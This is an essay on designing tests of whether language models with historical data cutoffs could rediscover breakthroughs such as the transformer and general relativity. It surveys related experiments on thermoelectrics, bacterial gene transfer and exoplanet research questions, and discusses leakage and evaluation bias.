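Recent science, unlike simulated worlds, offers discoveries that humans made. A cutoff of 2011 or early 2017 gives developers far more text than a cutoff of 1911. It also allows targets from machine learning, which testers can check by running them. The drawback is that by then researchers had already published most of the ingredients of the ideas a tester would ask for.

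### More text, and answers that run

Luo and colleagues gathered 54 billion tokens of text up to 1913 for TypewriterLM. FineWeb, the collection of web pages used to train Talkie's modern twin, held about 15 trillion tokens when it came out in 2024. It draws on copies of the web dating back to 2013, more than a quarter of them from before 2017. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2016 could therefore probably learn from a few trillion tokens, including program code and long discussions of how to train neural networks.

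Developers already train small models with recent cutoffs. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes 12 models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on about 100 billion tokens, and took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours on A100 graphics processors. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar series, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds versions that answer questions, one with a cutoff of 1999. These projects mainly serve finance, and nobody built the models for invention. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that each new cutoff requires heavy curation and another training run.

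Web pages are harder to date than books because people edit them. A blog post from 2015 may include a paragraph its author added in 2019, and a researcher can replace a 2016 draft paper with a 2018 version that cites newer work. The date a crawler copied the page is safer to use, since a copy made in 2016 can't contain anything written later. A developer who instead sorts recent copies by the date printed on the page may include later text. A 2011 cutoff is earlier than any of FineWeb's copies, so it would require older web archives.

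Machine-learning ideas are also easier to judge than vague remarks about gravity, because they can be tested directly. If a model proposes a new kind of neural network, the tester can train it and measure how well it works, just as Zhao and colleagues ran their models' programs to see whether the models had reinvented an algorithm. The model can also do its own experiments, which Hassabis thought a machine would need to acquire scientific taste.

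### The transformer's parts before June 2017

Evans listed the transformer among the ideas that a model with a 1989 cutoff might reinvent. A 2011 cutoff would still exclude most of modern deep learning, while an early-2017 cutoff would exclude little more than the transformer. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published the design in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, as a system for translating languages.

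KubeDojo's *Attention Is All You Need*, an online history, traces the immediate background to two papers from 2014. Ilya Sutskever and colleagues built a translator from two recurrent networks, which handle a sentence one word at a time. The first compressed the sentence into a fixed number of values, and the second wrote the translation from them. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues then added attention, which let the second network look back at every word of the original and weigh how much each mattered for the next word of the translation.

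A recurrent network can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so adding more processors doesn't speed it up much. According to *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026), the 2017 team was dissatisfied with how hard these networks were to train and wanted a design that allowed parallel processing. They replaced the recurrence with self-attention, which lets every word attend directly to the other words in its sentence.

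The network computes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. To update word i, it compares that word's query with the key of every word j, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

weight of word j = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, 64 in the original design. Dividing by √d matters because the products get larger as the lists get longer. If the numbers in the lists are random with variance 1, a typical product is about 8 in size. Without the division, a word with a score of 8 would get about 3,000 times the weight of a word with a score of 0, and the network would attend to almost nothing else. Dividing by 8 reduces this ratio to about 2.7.

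Self-attention also needed little computation for sentences of ordinary length. The computation in a layer grows with n²d for self-attention and nd² for a recurrent network, where n is the number of words and d is now the size of the network's representation of a word. For 50 words and representations of size 512, self-attention needs about a tenth as much computation as a recurrent network.

*Context Collapse* (2026) gives a short list of the transformer's parts. The table adds the scaling and the absence of recurrence to that list, and shows how much of the design was already published by the end of 2016.

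| Part | What it does | In print by the end of 2016? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | weighs the words of the original sentence | yes, 2014 |
| Self-attention | relates words in the same sentence | yes, 2016, mostly alongside recurrent networks |
| Several attention heads | run attention several times side by side | not in this form |
| Scaling by √d | keeps the weights from becoming extreme | no |
| Feed-forward network | processes each word separately | yes, as a convolution one word wide |
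| Residual connections | add a layer's input to its output | yes, 2015 |
| Layer normalisation | keeps the numbers in a layer to a similar scale | yes, 2016 |
| Positional encodings | tell the network the order of the words | yes, in a 2015 memory network |
| No recurrence or convolution | lets attention do all the mixing of words | not for translation |

*A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025) makes the same point about attention, which predates the 2017 paper. The idea of translating without recurrence was also available, since DeepMind had published a translator in October 2016 that used only convolutions, which combine neighbouring words. The remaining step was to see that attention could replace both recurrence and convolutions, and to make that work. Many researchers knew all the parts and did not take this step, so it was not trivial, but it was much smaller than the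 step from Newton's gravity to Einstein's.

### A test with a cutoff at the end of 2016

Lynskey's *The Transformer Paper* dates Google's first prototype to early 2017, so a cutoff at the end of 2016 would give a model roughly the knowledge the team started with. A cutoff in early June 2017 would give it more help, because in May researchers at Facebook published a fast translator that combined convolutions with attention and information about word positions, a design close to the transformer.

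The model could learn from web copies made before 2017, papers in the versions available then, and program code as it stood in December 2016. The test computer's software needs a cutoff too. Current versions of PyTorch, a popular neural network library, include a component called Transformer, so a model that looked through the library would find the answer. A release of Google's TensorFlow library from late 2016 would avoid this. The model under test would probably be a transformer itself, as the DatedGPT models are, but that shouldn't help it unless it can read its own configuration file.

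Post-training would need the same care. DatedGPT's developers made each model's instruction examples from documents of its own period, and that method would suit this test.

The wording of the task determines how much of the discovery is left for the model to make. Asking for a translation architecture that processes all the words in parallel reveals the team's diagnosis as well as their goal. Even the word "architecture" suggests that the improvement should come from the design rather than from more data or longer training. A more neutral task would be to get the best possible score on a standard English–German translation test with a fixed amount of computing. The model would then have to work out that recurrence was holding the system back.

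Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model for 12 hours on eight P100 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours, and their larger one for three and a half days, or 672 GPU-hours. A budget of 100 runs at the smaller size would be 9,600 GPU-hours on those chips. That seems enough for the AI being tested to try a few unpromising directions first. With thousands of times more compute, it could search through designs almost mechanically. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google had already done something similar in 2016, using 800 GPUs at once to search for good networks.

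The rule for keeping or dropping an idea also matters. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) followed a modern AI agent as it designed an image-recognition network under an unusual restriction on the use of attention. The agent rediscovered some well-known results but missed others that its brief named. The study attributed most of the bias in the agent's choice of hypotheses to the workflow's evaluation rule, and the rest to caution after bold ideas failed and attachment to familiar papers. This bias could easily spoil a transformer test, because the first rough version of a new design often loses to a well-tuned old one. If the workflow kept only changes that raised the score immediately, the model would probably use its budget adjusting recurrent networks.

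To count as reaching the transformer, an answer should meet one standard for its score and another for its design. Translation researchers use BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches human translations. On the English–German test, Google's best single recurrent system scored 24.6, the smaller transformer 27.3 and the larger one 28.4. A score of 27 within the budget would be a reasonable threshold, but it would not be sufficient, because in 2018 another Google team slightly beat the transformer on the same test with a recurrent network that used some of the transformer's training techniques.

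The design standard could require that words exchange information only through attention, with no recurrence or convolution, and that the network get word order in some other way. A model shouldn't have to propose eight attention heads or the sine waves that Vaswani and colleagues used to mark positions. It should get no extra credit for residual connections, which it could have copied. If it reached the score with a different design, the tester should record that separately, since it might be a good invention that researchers missed.

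The later DatedGPT models could serve as controls, much like Talkie's modern twin. But with 1.3 billion parameters, even the 2019 model might be unable to build a transformer that trains, although it probably learned from descriptions of one. A serious test would need larger models.

Nobody appears to have published such a test. The nearest experiments use modern models and newer machine-learning results. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) takes research questions and experimental set-ups from three papers chosen for oral presentation in 2025 and 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It gives the questions, without the papers' findings, to groups that start with six agents, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. After each run, another agent writes three separate reports. A finding counts as rediscovered only if a report states a substantively similar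 finding and provides evidence for it.

The evidence rule stops an agent from reciting a result, but an agent that remembers the result can still choose the experiments that will confirm it. The submissions for the 2025 conference went online in autumn 2024, so models released in 2026 may well have learned from them.

Unpublished results are less likely to be in a model's training data. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the work. The agents ran real experiments using hundreds of GPU-hours without trouble, but they didn't substantively answer either question. They did produce some minor findings that the reviewers considered relevant. They also settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers had told them to explore for a minimum amount of time.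 An agent with the same habit would probably not reach an idea like the transformer's removal of recurrence.

### Thermoelectric materials from dated abstracts

Tests on discoveries made after a system's training data ended are older than chatbots. The best-known early example is *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, a 2019 *Nature* paper by Vahe Tshitoyan, John Dagdelen and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They asked whether old abstracts could be used to identify thermoelectric materials, which turn temperature differences into electricity, before anyone had studied them for that purpose.

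Tshitoyan and colleagues used 3.3 million scientific abstracts and a program called Word2vec, which represents each word as a list of 200 numbers. The program adjusts the numbers until each word's list helps to predict the words around it, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. The researchers then compared the lists for chemical compounds with the list for "thermoelectric", using

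similarity = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A compound can score well even if no abstract mentions it together with "thermoelectric", because authors describe it in words they also use for known thermoelectrics.

For the historical test, they built 18 sets of lists, each from abstracts published before a different year between 2001 and 2018. From each set they took the 50 highest-ranked compounds that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics, and checked whether researchers later studied them. On average, these compounds were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen compound to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. In the lists built from abstracts published before 2009, CuGaTe₂ ranked among the top five. Researchers reported in 2012 that it was a good thermoelectric.

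This is probably the cleanest cutoff in any of these experiments, because the program learned only from the dated abstracts, with no post-training, and no modern model judged the results. But the target was modest, since the test counted whether someone later studied a compound, whether or not it turned out to be good. The program's advantage also fell from eight times to three when the comparison was limited to compounds that calculations showed to have a band gap, an electronic property that useful thermoelectrics usually have. Some of the apparent foresight was therefore just a preference for the right general class of material.

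### The AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

In February 2025, Google announced an AI "co-scientist", a group of Gemini-based agents that propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them in a tournament. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London tested it on a question about how genes move between bacteria. According to the university's article *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, checking its answers to an open question could take years, so the group chose a question they had already answered through their own experiments.

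The question was how the same cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands) had got into many different species of bacteria. These are stretches of DNA that sit inside bacterial chromosomes and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They make their own capsid, the protein shell that carries DNA from cell to cell, but no tail. A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, uses its tail to attach to a bacterium and inject its DNA, and a given tail fits only some bacteria. Penadés's group had found that the islands' capsids attach to tails from various phages, and each kind of tail lets the islands enter different bacteria.

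The co-scientist ranked this hypothesis first. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, report that the system took two days and received "only minimal background information". Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, also assessed the five highest-ranked hypotheses and say that some of these opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

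The system could search the web, so for the test to be valid, the answer had to be missing from the web as well as from the model's training text. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the group had held back its results because of a pending patent. Direct leakage of the finding therefore seems unlikely. The dispute is about what the researchers put in the prompt.

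According to Horizons, the system received the research question, the introduction and the list of references. *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a New Scientist article, reports that the material included the group's 2023 paper on how these islands steal phage tails. Given that paper, the main thing left to work out was that the tails could come from phages of other species. The article says that in 2023 the researchers thought the islands could take tails only from phages in the same cell, and suggests that the system may have succeeded partly because it missed this supposed limit. Penadés told the magazine that everything was already published, but "in different bits", and that the system put them together.

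The introduction may also have helped, because people who write one after they know the result tend to mention the facts that lead up to it, even when they leave out the result. Hla gave GPT-1900 the same kind of help when he listed the assumptions of classical physics. It is hard to call all this help "minimal" for such a specialised question.

Penadés also said that other AI systems had failed to find the answer, which suggests that the prompt didn't simply give it away. But Google's system ran for two days, and the experiment covers only one question. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the study was more of a showcase than a full technical account, and that scientists couldn't easily repeat it without Google. A useful repeat would leave out the 2023 paper, or give the same material to microbiologists from another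 field. If half of those microbiologists named phage tails within a day, the match would be much less impressive.

In *sparks of original thought*, a forum discussion of the case, one commenter argued that the system had interpolated from information it was given, and another replied that by a strict enough standard nobody has ever had an original thought. That seems right, and the 2017 team would fail that standard too. It is more useful to ask how far apart the pieces of information were. Here they were close, since a single research group had published the most important one two years earlier and asked the question itself. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in the *Nature* paper as largely straightforward, such as that a certain drug will work for a certain disease.

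### Ten questions about distant planets

Penadés's group chose the question, and Tshitoyan and colleagues chose thermoelectrics. Mao (2026) tried to automate the choice of question in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*. The system gathers published evidence up to 31 December 2020, generates research questions from it, and checks whether astronomers took up those questions between 2021 and 2026.

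The collection covers 2,512 papers on the atmospheres of planets around other stars. When such a planet passes in front of its star, some starlight filters through its atmosphere, and gases there absorb particular colours. A language model extracted 353 claims from the abstracts of 100 of the papers, and simple rules then found 161 pairs of claims from different papers that might conflict. A human reviewer examined the top 16 pairs and found only one real contradiction. Measurements of sodium suggested winds of about 8 kilometres per second on the planet HD 189733 b, while measurements of carbon monoxide and water suggested about 1.7.

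The system turned this contradiction and other weak points in the evidence, such as conclusions that rested on a single dataset, into 11 questions. Human editing reduced them to 10. The system ranked them with the formula

priority = 0.35S + 0.25T + 0.20F + 0.10N + 0.10G

where S is scientific significance, T the strength of the tension in the evidence, F feasibility, N novelty and G the expected gain in information. Mao gave novelty a low weight on purpose, because the questions come from existing evidence.

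A language model then compared each question with 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026. It judged that later work had answered two questions and partly addressed seven, and that astronomers had independently posed the remaining one, which is still open. One of the system's questions was whether the surprisingly low amount of water reported on the planet HD 209458 b was real or an artefact of the analysis. Reanalyses in 2025 found a normal amount, so the earlier claim was wrong.

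The ten-out-of-ten result is limited evidence because there is no comparison group. These are some of the most studied planets outside the solar system, and Mao found the later papers by searching for the planets by name. If 95% of sensible questions about such planets were addressed in later work, all ten would be addressed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Mao acknowledges the problem and proposes comparing the system's questions with questions sampled from review articles and with ones that a language model writes without the evidence graph.

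Later knowledge could also enter in several places. The cutoff applies to the papers, but Mao describes no control for what the language model learned in training about astronomy after 2020. That model extracts the claims, phrases the questions and scores their significance, and a model from the same family judges the outcome. The human reviewer who decided which tensions were real also worked after the cutoff. One question asks whether observations by the James Webb Space Telescope have confirmed predictions from before its launch about the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1, but the telescope launched in December 2021, a year after the cutoff. Mao says that editors reframed a question for the historical test, and this appears to be the one.

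### Ideas that a field resists

All three tests give higher scores to ideas that match what researchers did soon afterwards. That suits a new thermoelectric compound, which specialists can recognise as reasonable to try, but it can undervalue an idea that changes the field. Most physicists did not accept Einstein's 1905 proposal of light quanta for well over a decade. When Planck and three colleagues recommended him for the Prussian Academy of Sciences in 1913, they excused the proposal as a case where he had missed the target. A judge who compared it with the physics papers of 1906 to 1911 might well have rated it poorly. Mao makes a milder version of this point, that a question the community ignored may still have been valuable.

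Word2vec can only place compounds near words that already appear in the literature, so it could not have ranked anything by its closeness to "curved spacetime" before someone had written about curved spacetime. The co-scientist produced a hypothesis that nobody had published, but islands, capsids and phage tails were all familiar to the researchers who posed the question. Success on such findings is good evidence that a system can connect published facts within an existing framework, but weak evidence that it could replace the framework, because none of these tasks required that.

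The transformer falls in between. Its designers worked with familiar parts and an agreed measure of success, but they had to give up a component that most translation researchers treated as essential. The design's importance was also hard to see in 2017. It beat the best earlier result on the English–German test by about two BLEU points, and had a larger effect only later, when other teams trained much bigger versions on much more text. A translation test could establish that a model had reached the design, but the score would not distinguish the design from an ordinary good improvement.

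## Which breakthrough to ask for: general relativity and the alternatives

General relativity is a much bigger breakthrough than the transformer. It replaced a theory of gravity that had worked almost perfectly for two centuries with one built on different concepts. Einstein worked on it from 1907 to 1915 and published as he went, so the cutoff year determines how much of his work the model can learn from.

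### Einstein's problem in 1907

In 1907 Einstein was a clerk in the Bern patent office, writing a review article about special relativity. Newton's theory of gravity didn't fit with special relativity, because it says the Sun pulls on the Earth instantly, while in special relativity observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same instant.

Other experts weren't worried. Norton writes in *Einstein for Everyone* that there were many ways to adjust Newton's theory so that gravity travelled at a finite speed, and that all of them changed the theory's predictions only very slightly. Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski, the mathematician who introduced spacetime, thought the difficulty was that there were too many good solutions.

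Einstein noticed that in these adjusted theories a body moving sideways falls a little more slowly. In the simplest case its downward acceleration is

g (1 − v²/c²)

where g is the usual acceleration, v the sideways speed and c the speed of light. For a bullet moving at one kilometre per second, the reduction is about one part in 90 billion. Other physicists knew about the effect and ignored it because nobody could have measured it. Einstein wouldn't accept any exception to Galileo's rule that all bodies fall alike. Norton guesses that he was bothered by the thought of a hot body, whose atoms move faster, falling differently from a cold one.

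No measurement forced him to do this. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, notes that the only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy also says that experiments had confirmed the equality of inertial mass (resistance to being pushed) and gravitational mass (response to gravity) to one part in a billion. A model with a 1911 cutoff might not have that figure in its training data, because Loránd Eötvös reported a precision of one part in 20 million in 1890, and his group's full account of its better measurements came out only in 1922.

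Einstein made progress by realizing that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. The converse is the elevator thought experiment that Hla gave to GPT-1900, in which acceleration imitates gravity. Einstein called this the equivalence principle. It means that all bodies must fall alike, because the floor is really accelerating towards them. He used it to work out that clocks run slower lower down in a gravitational field and that gravity bends light. All of this was in the last part of the 1907 review.

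He then spent most of his time on quantum theory until 1911, when he realised that astronomers could test the bending of light by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse. The angle he predicted for a ray grazing the Sun was

2GM / (c²R)

where G is Newton's gravitational constant and M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. This comes to about 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). It is also what Newton's theory gives if light consists of particles with mass, as Soldner had assumed in 1804.

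By the summer of 1912 Einstein had another clue, from a spinning disc. Moving rulers shrink along their direction of motion, so rulers laid around the rim shrink while rulers laid across the disc don't. If the rim moves at 60% of the speed of light, the rulers there shrink to 80% of their length, so more of them fit and the circumference measures about 3.93 times the diameter instead of 3.14. If acceleration changes geometry and is equivalent to gravity, gravity might involve geometry too.

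### The wrong equations of 1913

Einstein didn't know the mathematics of curved spaces, so he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, for help. Grossmann found a 1901 article by Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita that explained how to write equations that hold in any system of coordinates. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (Weinstein, 2023) describes how the two friends first explored equations of this kind and then discarded them in 1913. The theory they published that year is known as the Entwurf theory, after the German word for "outline" in its title. *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* (Sauer, 2013) treats it as a precursor of the final theory.

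Einstein and Grossmann's 1913 theory already described gravity as what we would now call the curvature of spacetime, but it had the wrong field equations, which determine how much curvature a given amount of matter produces. Grossmann had written down a quantity very close to the right one, but he and Einstein gave it up after he reported that it didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak, unchanging fields like the Sun's. According to Janssen and Renn's *Untying the Knot*, Einstein considered the final field equations in his private Zurich notebook about three years before he published them.

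Historians still argue about why Einstein rejected them. Norton thinks one reason was that Einstein was wrongly convinced that space around the Sun was flat, whereas the correct equations make it curved. Another was that he found it hard to stop treating coordinates, which are only labels for places and times, as physically real. He even devised an argument that equations valid in all coordinates were impossible. Janssen, in *‘No Success Like Failure . . .’*, calls this argument "a fig leaf" for the weakness of the 1913 equations.

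The assumption of flat space also gave the wrong amount of bending. In the final theory, the deflection is 1.75 arcseconds, half from the effect of gravity on time and half from the curvature of space. The Entwurf theory predicted only the first half. In August 1914 the astronomer Erwin Freundlich went to Crimea to photograph an eclipse, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. A successful expedition would have contradicted the Entwurf theory.

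### Four papers in November 1915

By the autumn of 1915 Einstein knew that his theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and didn't make rotation relative, as he had wanted. An argument that its equations were the only possible ones had also failed. He went back to the approach of 1912 and sent the Prussian Academy a paper a week, on 4, 11, 18 and 25 November. The equations of 11 November were

Rᵢₖ = −κTᵢₖ

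and those of 25 November were

Rᵢₖ = −κ(Tᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖT)

Here Rᵢₖ describes curvature, Tᵢₖ describes matter and energy, T is a single number calculated from Tᵢₖ, gᵢₖ specifies distances and times, and κ is a constant. Without the extra term, the equations conflict with the conservation of energy for ordinary matter.

In the empty space around the Sun there is no matter, so both versions reduce to Rᵢₖ = 0. That is why Einstein could get Mercury's orbit right on 18 November, a week before he had the right equations. The closest point of the orbit moves forward on each trip by

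6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where a is the orbit's average radius and e measures how far it departs from a circle. This is about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds, as astronomers had observed. A judge who checked a model's theory only against Mercury would have passed the incorrect version.

The mathematician David Hilbert, in Göttingen, had been working seriously on the same problem since Einstein's visit that summer. His paper is dated 20 November, five days before Einstein's last one. *Standing on the Shoulders of a Dwarf*, a historical essay on the Entwurf theory, quotes the physicist Kip Thorne's dramatic version, in which Hilbert finds the law by an elegant route while Einstein makes "mathematical mistake after mistake".

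Renn and Stachel (2007) disagree. The printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper do not contain the explicit field equations, and his theory at that stage was in many ways closer to Einstein's earlier ones. Hilbert changed it only after Einstein's final paper appeared on 2 December. The conference abstract *On The Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute* objects that someone has cut away part of a sheet of the proofs, so the proofs can't show what Hilbert had. This is a fair objection to the claim about the explicit equations, but it doesn't affect the surviving pages, where Hilbert says that the theory needs four extra equations that don't hold in all coordinates.

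Whether or not Hilbert came first, he got most of the way in about five months, starting from Einstein's published framework. This gives some idea of how hard the remaining problem was for a great mathematician.

### What each cutoff leaves to find

Besides the cutoffs of 1901 and 1911, Hassabis has suggested 1910. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he asks whether a system with that cutoff could find general relativity and says that "for now, the answer is clearly no". The table compares these years with two others.

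| Cutoff | Already in print | Left to find |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1901 | the failure to detect the ether, Lorentz's early theory, the geometry of curved spaces | special relativity, then all of general relativity |
| June 1905, just before Einstein's paper | also Lorentz's equations of 1904 and Poincaré's corrections | a new understanding of time, then all of general relativity |
| End of 1910 | also special relativity, spacetime, the equivalence principle and its effects on clocks and light | gravity as curvature, and the field equations |
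| End of 1911 | also the eclipse test and the predicted angle | the same |
| End of 1913 | also gravity as curvature, with the wrong field equations | the right field equations |

A model with a 1901 cutoff would have the most left to discover, though even its training text could include Poincaré's 1900 suggestion that observers might set their clocks by exchanging light signals. By June 1905 the equations were also in print, so a model with that cutoff would only have to find their interpretation. Physicists had treated the formula for a moving observer's time as a mathematical device, but Einstein took it to be, in Zahavy's words, "time plain and simple".

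The cutoffs of 1910 and 1911 both fall after Einstein thought of the equivalence principle, which he called the happiest thought of his life. A model trained on papers from before either cutoff could learn the principle from his 1907 review and the puzzle of the spinning disc from Paul Ehrenfest's 1909 paper. The remaining work is still hard. Norton calls Einstein's work with Grossmann in 1912 and 1913 the decisive period for the discovery, and Einstein needed three more years after it began. But he spent much of that time on mathematics and on correcting mistakes, which is probably the part current AI systems would do best.

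If the purpose is to test for an intuitive leap, as Hassabis says, a cutoff at the end of 1906 would be better than one in 1911. The model would have special relativity and its conflict with Newton's gravity, but would have to come up with the equivalence principle itself. The earlier cutoff would remove only five years of text.

Developers could use Evans's method of copying one model at each date to produce models with cutoffs of 1906, 1911 and 1913, then see which of them arrived at general relativity. If only the 1913 model did, that would show it could finish a theory Einstein had already begun, but not that it could start one itself.

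An English-only model would lack more than Einstein's German papers, because Ricci and Levi-Civita's article is in French.

### What makes a good target

Someone must have written down the evidence for the discovery before the cutoff, or the model's answer can only be a guess. Jupiter's moons are an extreme case. Galileo found four of them in January 1610 with a telescope, an instrument about a year old, so no book from before 1608 could have contained evidence for them.

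The test should also distinguish a discovery from a lucky guess. After Galileo announced his discovery of Jupiter's moons, Johannes Kepler suggested that Mars had two moons, since the Earth had one and Jupiter four. Asaph Hall did find two moons around Mars in 1877, but Kepler's reasoning was worthless. He also expected Venus and Mercury to have one each, and they have none. Kepler would have passed a test on the number of Mars's moons.

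The breakthrough should be one that nobody came too close to before the cutoff, because otherwise the model could repeat a forgotten predecessor's idea. Natural selection is a risky target for this reason. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced it together in July 1858, using evidence from geology, breeding and the study of wildlife, but Patrick Matthew had described much the same idea in 1831, in the appendix to a book about timber for warships. Few biologists noticed his account, but a model trained on everything in a library could easily have learned it.

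Natural selection is also hard to check, because it has no equation. In the 1830s the zoologist Edward Blyth described a mechanism like Darwin's but drew the opposite conclusion, that the struggle for survival removes abnormal animals and so keeps each species the same. A judge would therefore have to look for the whole argument: offspring vary, they inherit the variations, more are born than can survive, and the differences build up without limit until they produce new species. Also, some of the evidence was in Darwin's unpublished notebooks.

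Planck's law is much easier to check, but it depended on new measurements. Wien's formula and Planck's differ by less than 1% when a unit of light energy, hν, is five times kT, but when hν equals kT, Planck's gives 58% more energy than Wien's. The decisive Berlin measurements came in October 1900, so a model with a cutoff at the end of 1899 would have had good reason to think Wien's formula was nearly right.

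With those measurements, the formula itself was a fairly small step. Planck worked with a quantity that describes how the entropy of a vibration depends on its average energy U. Call it Q. Wien's formula amounts to Q = aU, and the new measurements implied Q = bU² at long wavelengths. Planck tried the sum, Q = aU + bU², and solving for U gives

U = (a/b) / (e^(a/T) − 1)

This is his law, with a = hν/k and b = 1/k. BACON-like programs do something similar when they combine terms until a formula fits. Introducing the energy units, which he needed to derive the formula, was a much larger step.

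Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, though they admit that the boundaries are blurred. They count general relativity as a new framework, and they know of no framework discovered by an AI system. Planck's early formula, like Kepler's laws, fitted the data without an underlying principle. Programs have been finding formulas of this kind since the 1980s, which is a reason to test models on general relativity rather than on Planck's formula alone.

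| Target | Was the evidence in print? | How close were predecessors? | Was a new experiment necessary? | Can a judge check the answer? | Does a wrong answer look different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity (1905) | yes | very close: Lorentz and Poincaré | no | the equations, yes; the interpretation, less easily | no, Lorentz's theory gives the same predictions |
| Planck's law (1900) | only from that autumn | Wien's formula was close | yes | yes, against measurements | yes, at long wavelengths |
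| General relativity (1915) | yes | nobody close in 1906, Einstein himself by 1911 | no | yes, by equations and predictions | mostly |
| Natural selection (1858) | mostly | Matthew, in 1831 | no, but much fieldwork | only by reading the argument | sometimes |
| Jupiter's moons (1610) | no | none | yes, with a telescope | yes | not from a lucky guess |

General relativity is the best breakthrough to ask for, provided the cutoff is early enough, but the prompt can give away part of the answer. Shalyt and colleagues suggest giving the system "pre-relativistic observations plus consistency constraints" and seeing whether it can invent principles like Einstein's. Choosing the constraints was a large part of Einstein's work, though, since other physicists accepted tiny exceptions to the rule that all bodies fall alike.

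### Ideas that looked just as good

People choose these targets because they proved right. This is a kind of survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from successes because the failures are out of view. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, a rival of Einstein's, had a simpler theory of gravity. It kept the ordinary spacetime of special relativity and also predicted that bodies released from rest fall alike, whatever they are made of. The table shows what each theory predicted for the Sun's bending of starlight and for the unexplained part of Mercury's orbital drift.

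| Theory | Bending of light (arcseconds) | Mercury's extra drift (arcseconds per century) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, with light as particles | 0.87 | 0 |
| Nordström, 1913 | 0 | −7 |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 0.87 | 18 |
| Einstein, 1915 | 1.75 | 43 |

Astronomers had already measured 43 arcseconds for Mercury, but nobody measured the bending of light until 1919. Mercury was therefore the only available test in 1913, and both of that year's theories failed it. Nordström's was easier to work with. Janssen notes that it also leads to curved spacetime, as Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed in 1914. A model that answered "gravity is the curvature of spacetime" might have found Nordström's theory, so the judge would need to ask for the theory's prediction about light. A model that reached Nordström's theory from a 1911 cutoff would have matched the best researchers of the time but would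 still fail Hassabis's test.

Another difficulty is that some of Einstein's reasons for the theory did not hold up. He wanted to make all motion relative, and for years he hoped to explain inertia, the resistance of bodies to acceleration, entirely by the influence of other matter in the universe. Janssen shows that both attempts failed and that Einstein accepted this within a few years of completing the theory. A judge who knows modern physics might therefore mark a model down for giving the same reasons. Shalyt and colleagues give a simpler account, in which Einstein started from principles of symmetry and only then looked at the evidence. That is true of 1907, but Mercury's orbit was also one of the reasons he abandoned his 1913 theory.

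The same style of thinking later failed Einstein. According to Janssen, he spent most of the second half of his career searching in vain for a theory that would combine gravity with electromagnetism. Nobody would choose that theory as a test target, because there is no successful version to rediscover. A model trained to make bold unifying guesses would do well on general relativity but could be wrong nearly everywhere else, and a test with one famous target would not reveal this weakness.

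Astronomy offers a fairer pair of questions. In the 1840s Uranus was drifting from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846, very close to where he said. In 1859 he reported that Mercury was also drifting and again suggested unseen matter, which people took to be a planet called Vulcan. His reasoning was almost the same, but this time his conclusion was wrong because the fault was in Newton's theory.

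A tester could ask a model with an 1840 cutoff about Uranus's orbit and one with a 1906 cutoff about Mercury's. A model that always proposed a new planet would get one right, and so would a model that always proposed a new theory of gravity. To get both right, a model would need a reason to treat them differently. The 1906 model would have one, since astronomers had by then looked for Vulcan for over 40 years without finding it.

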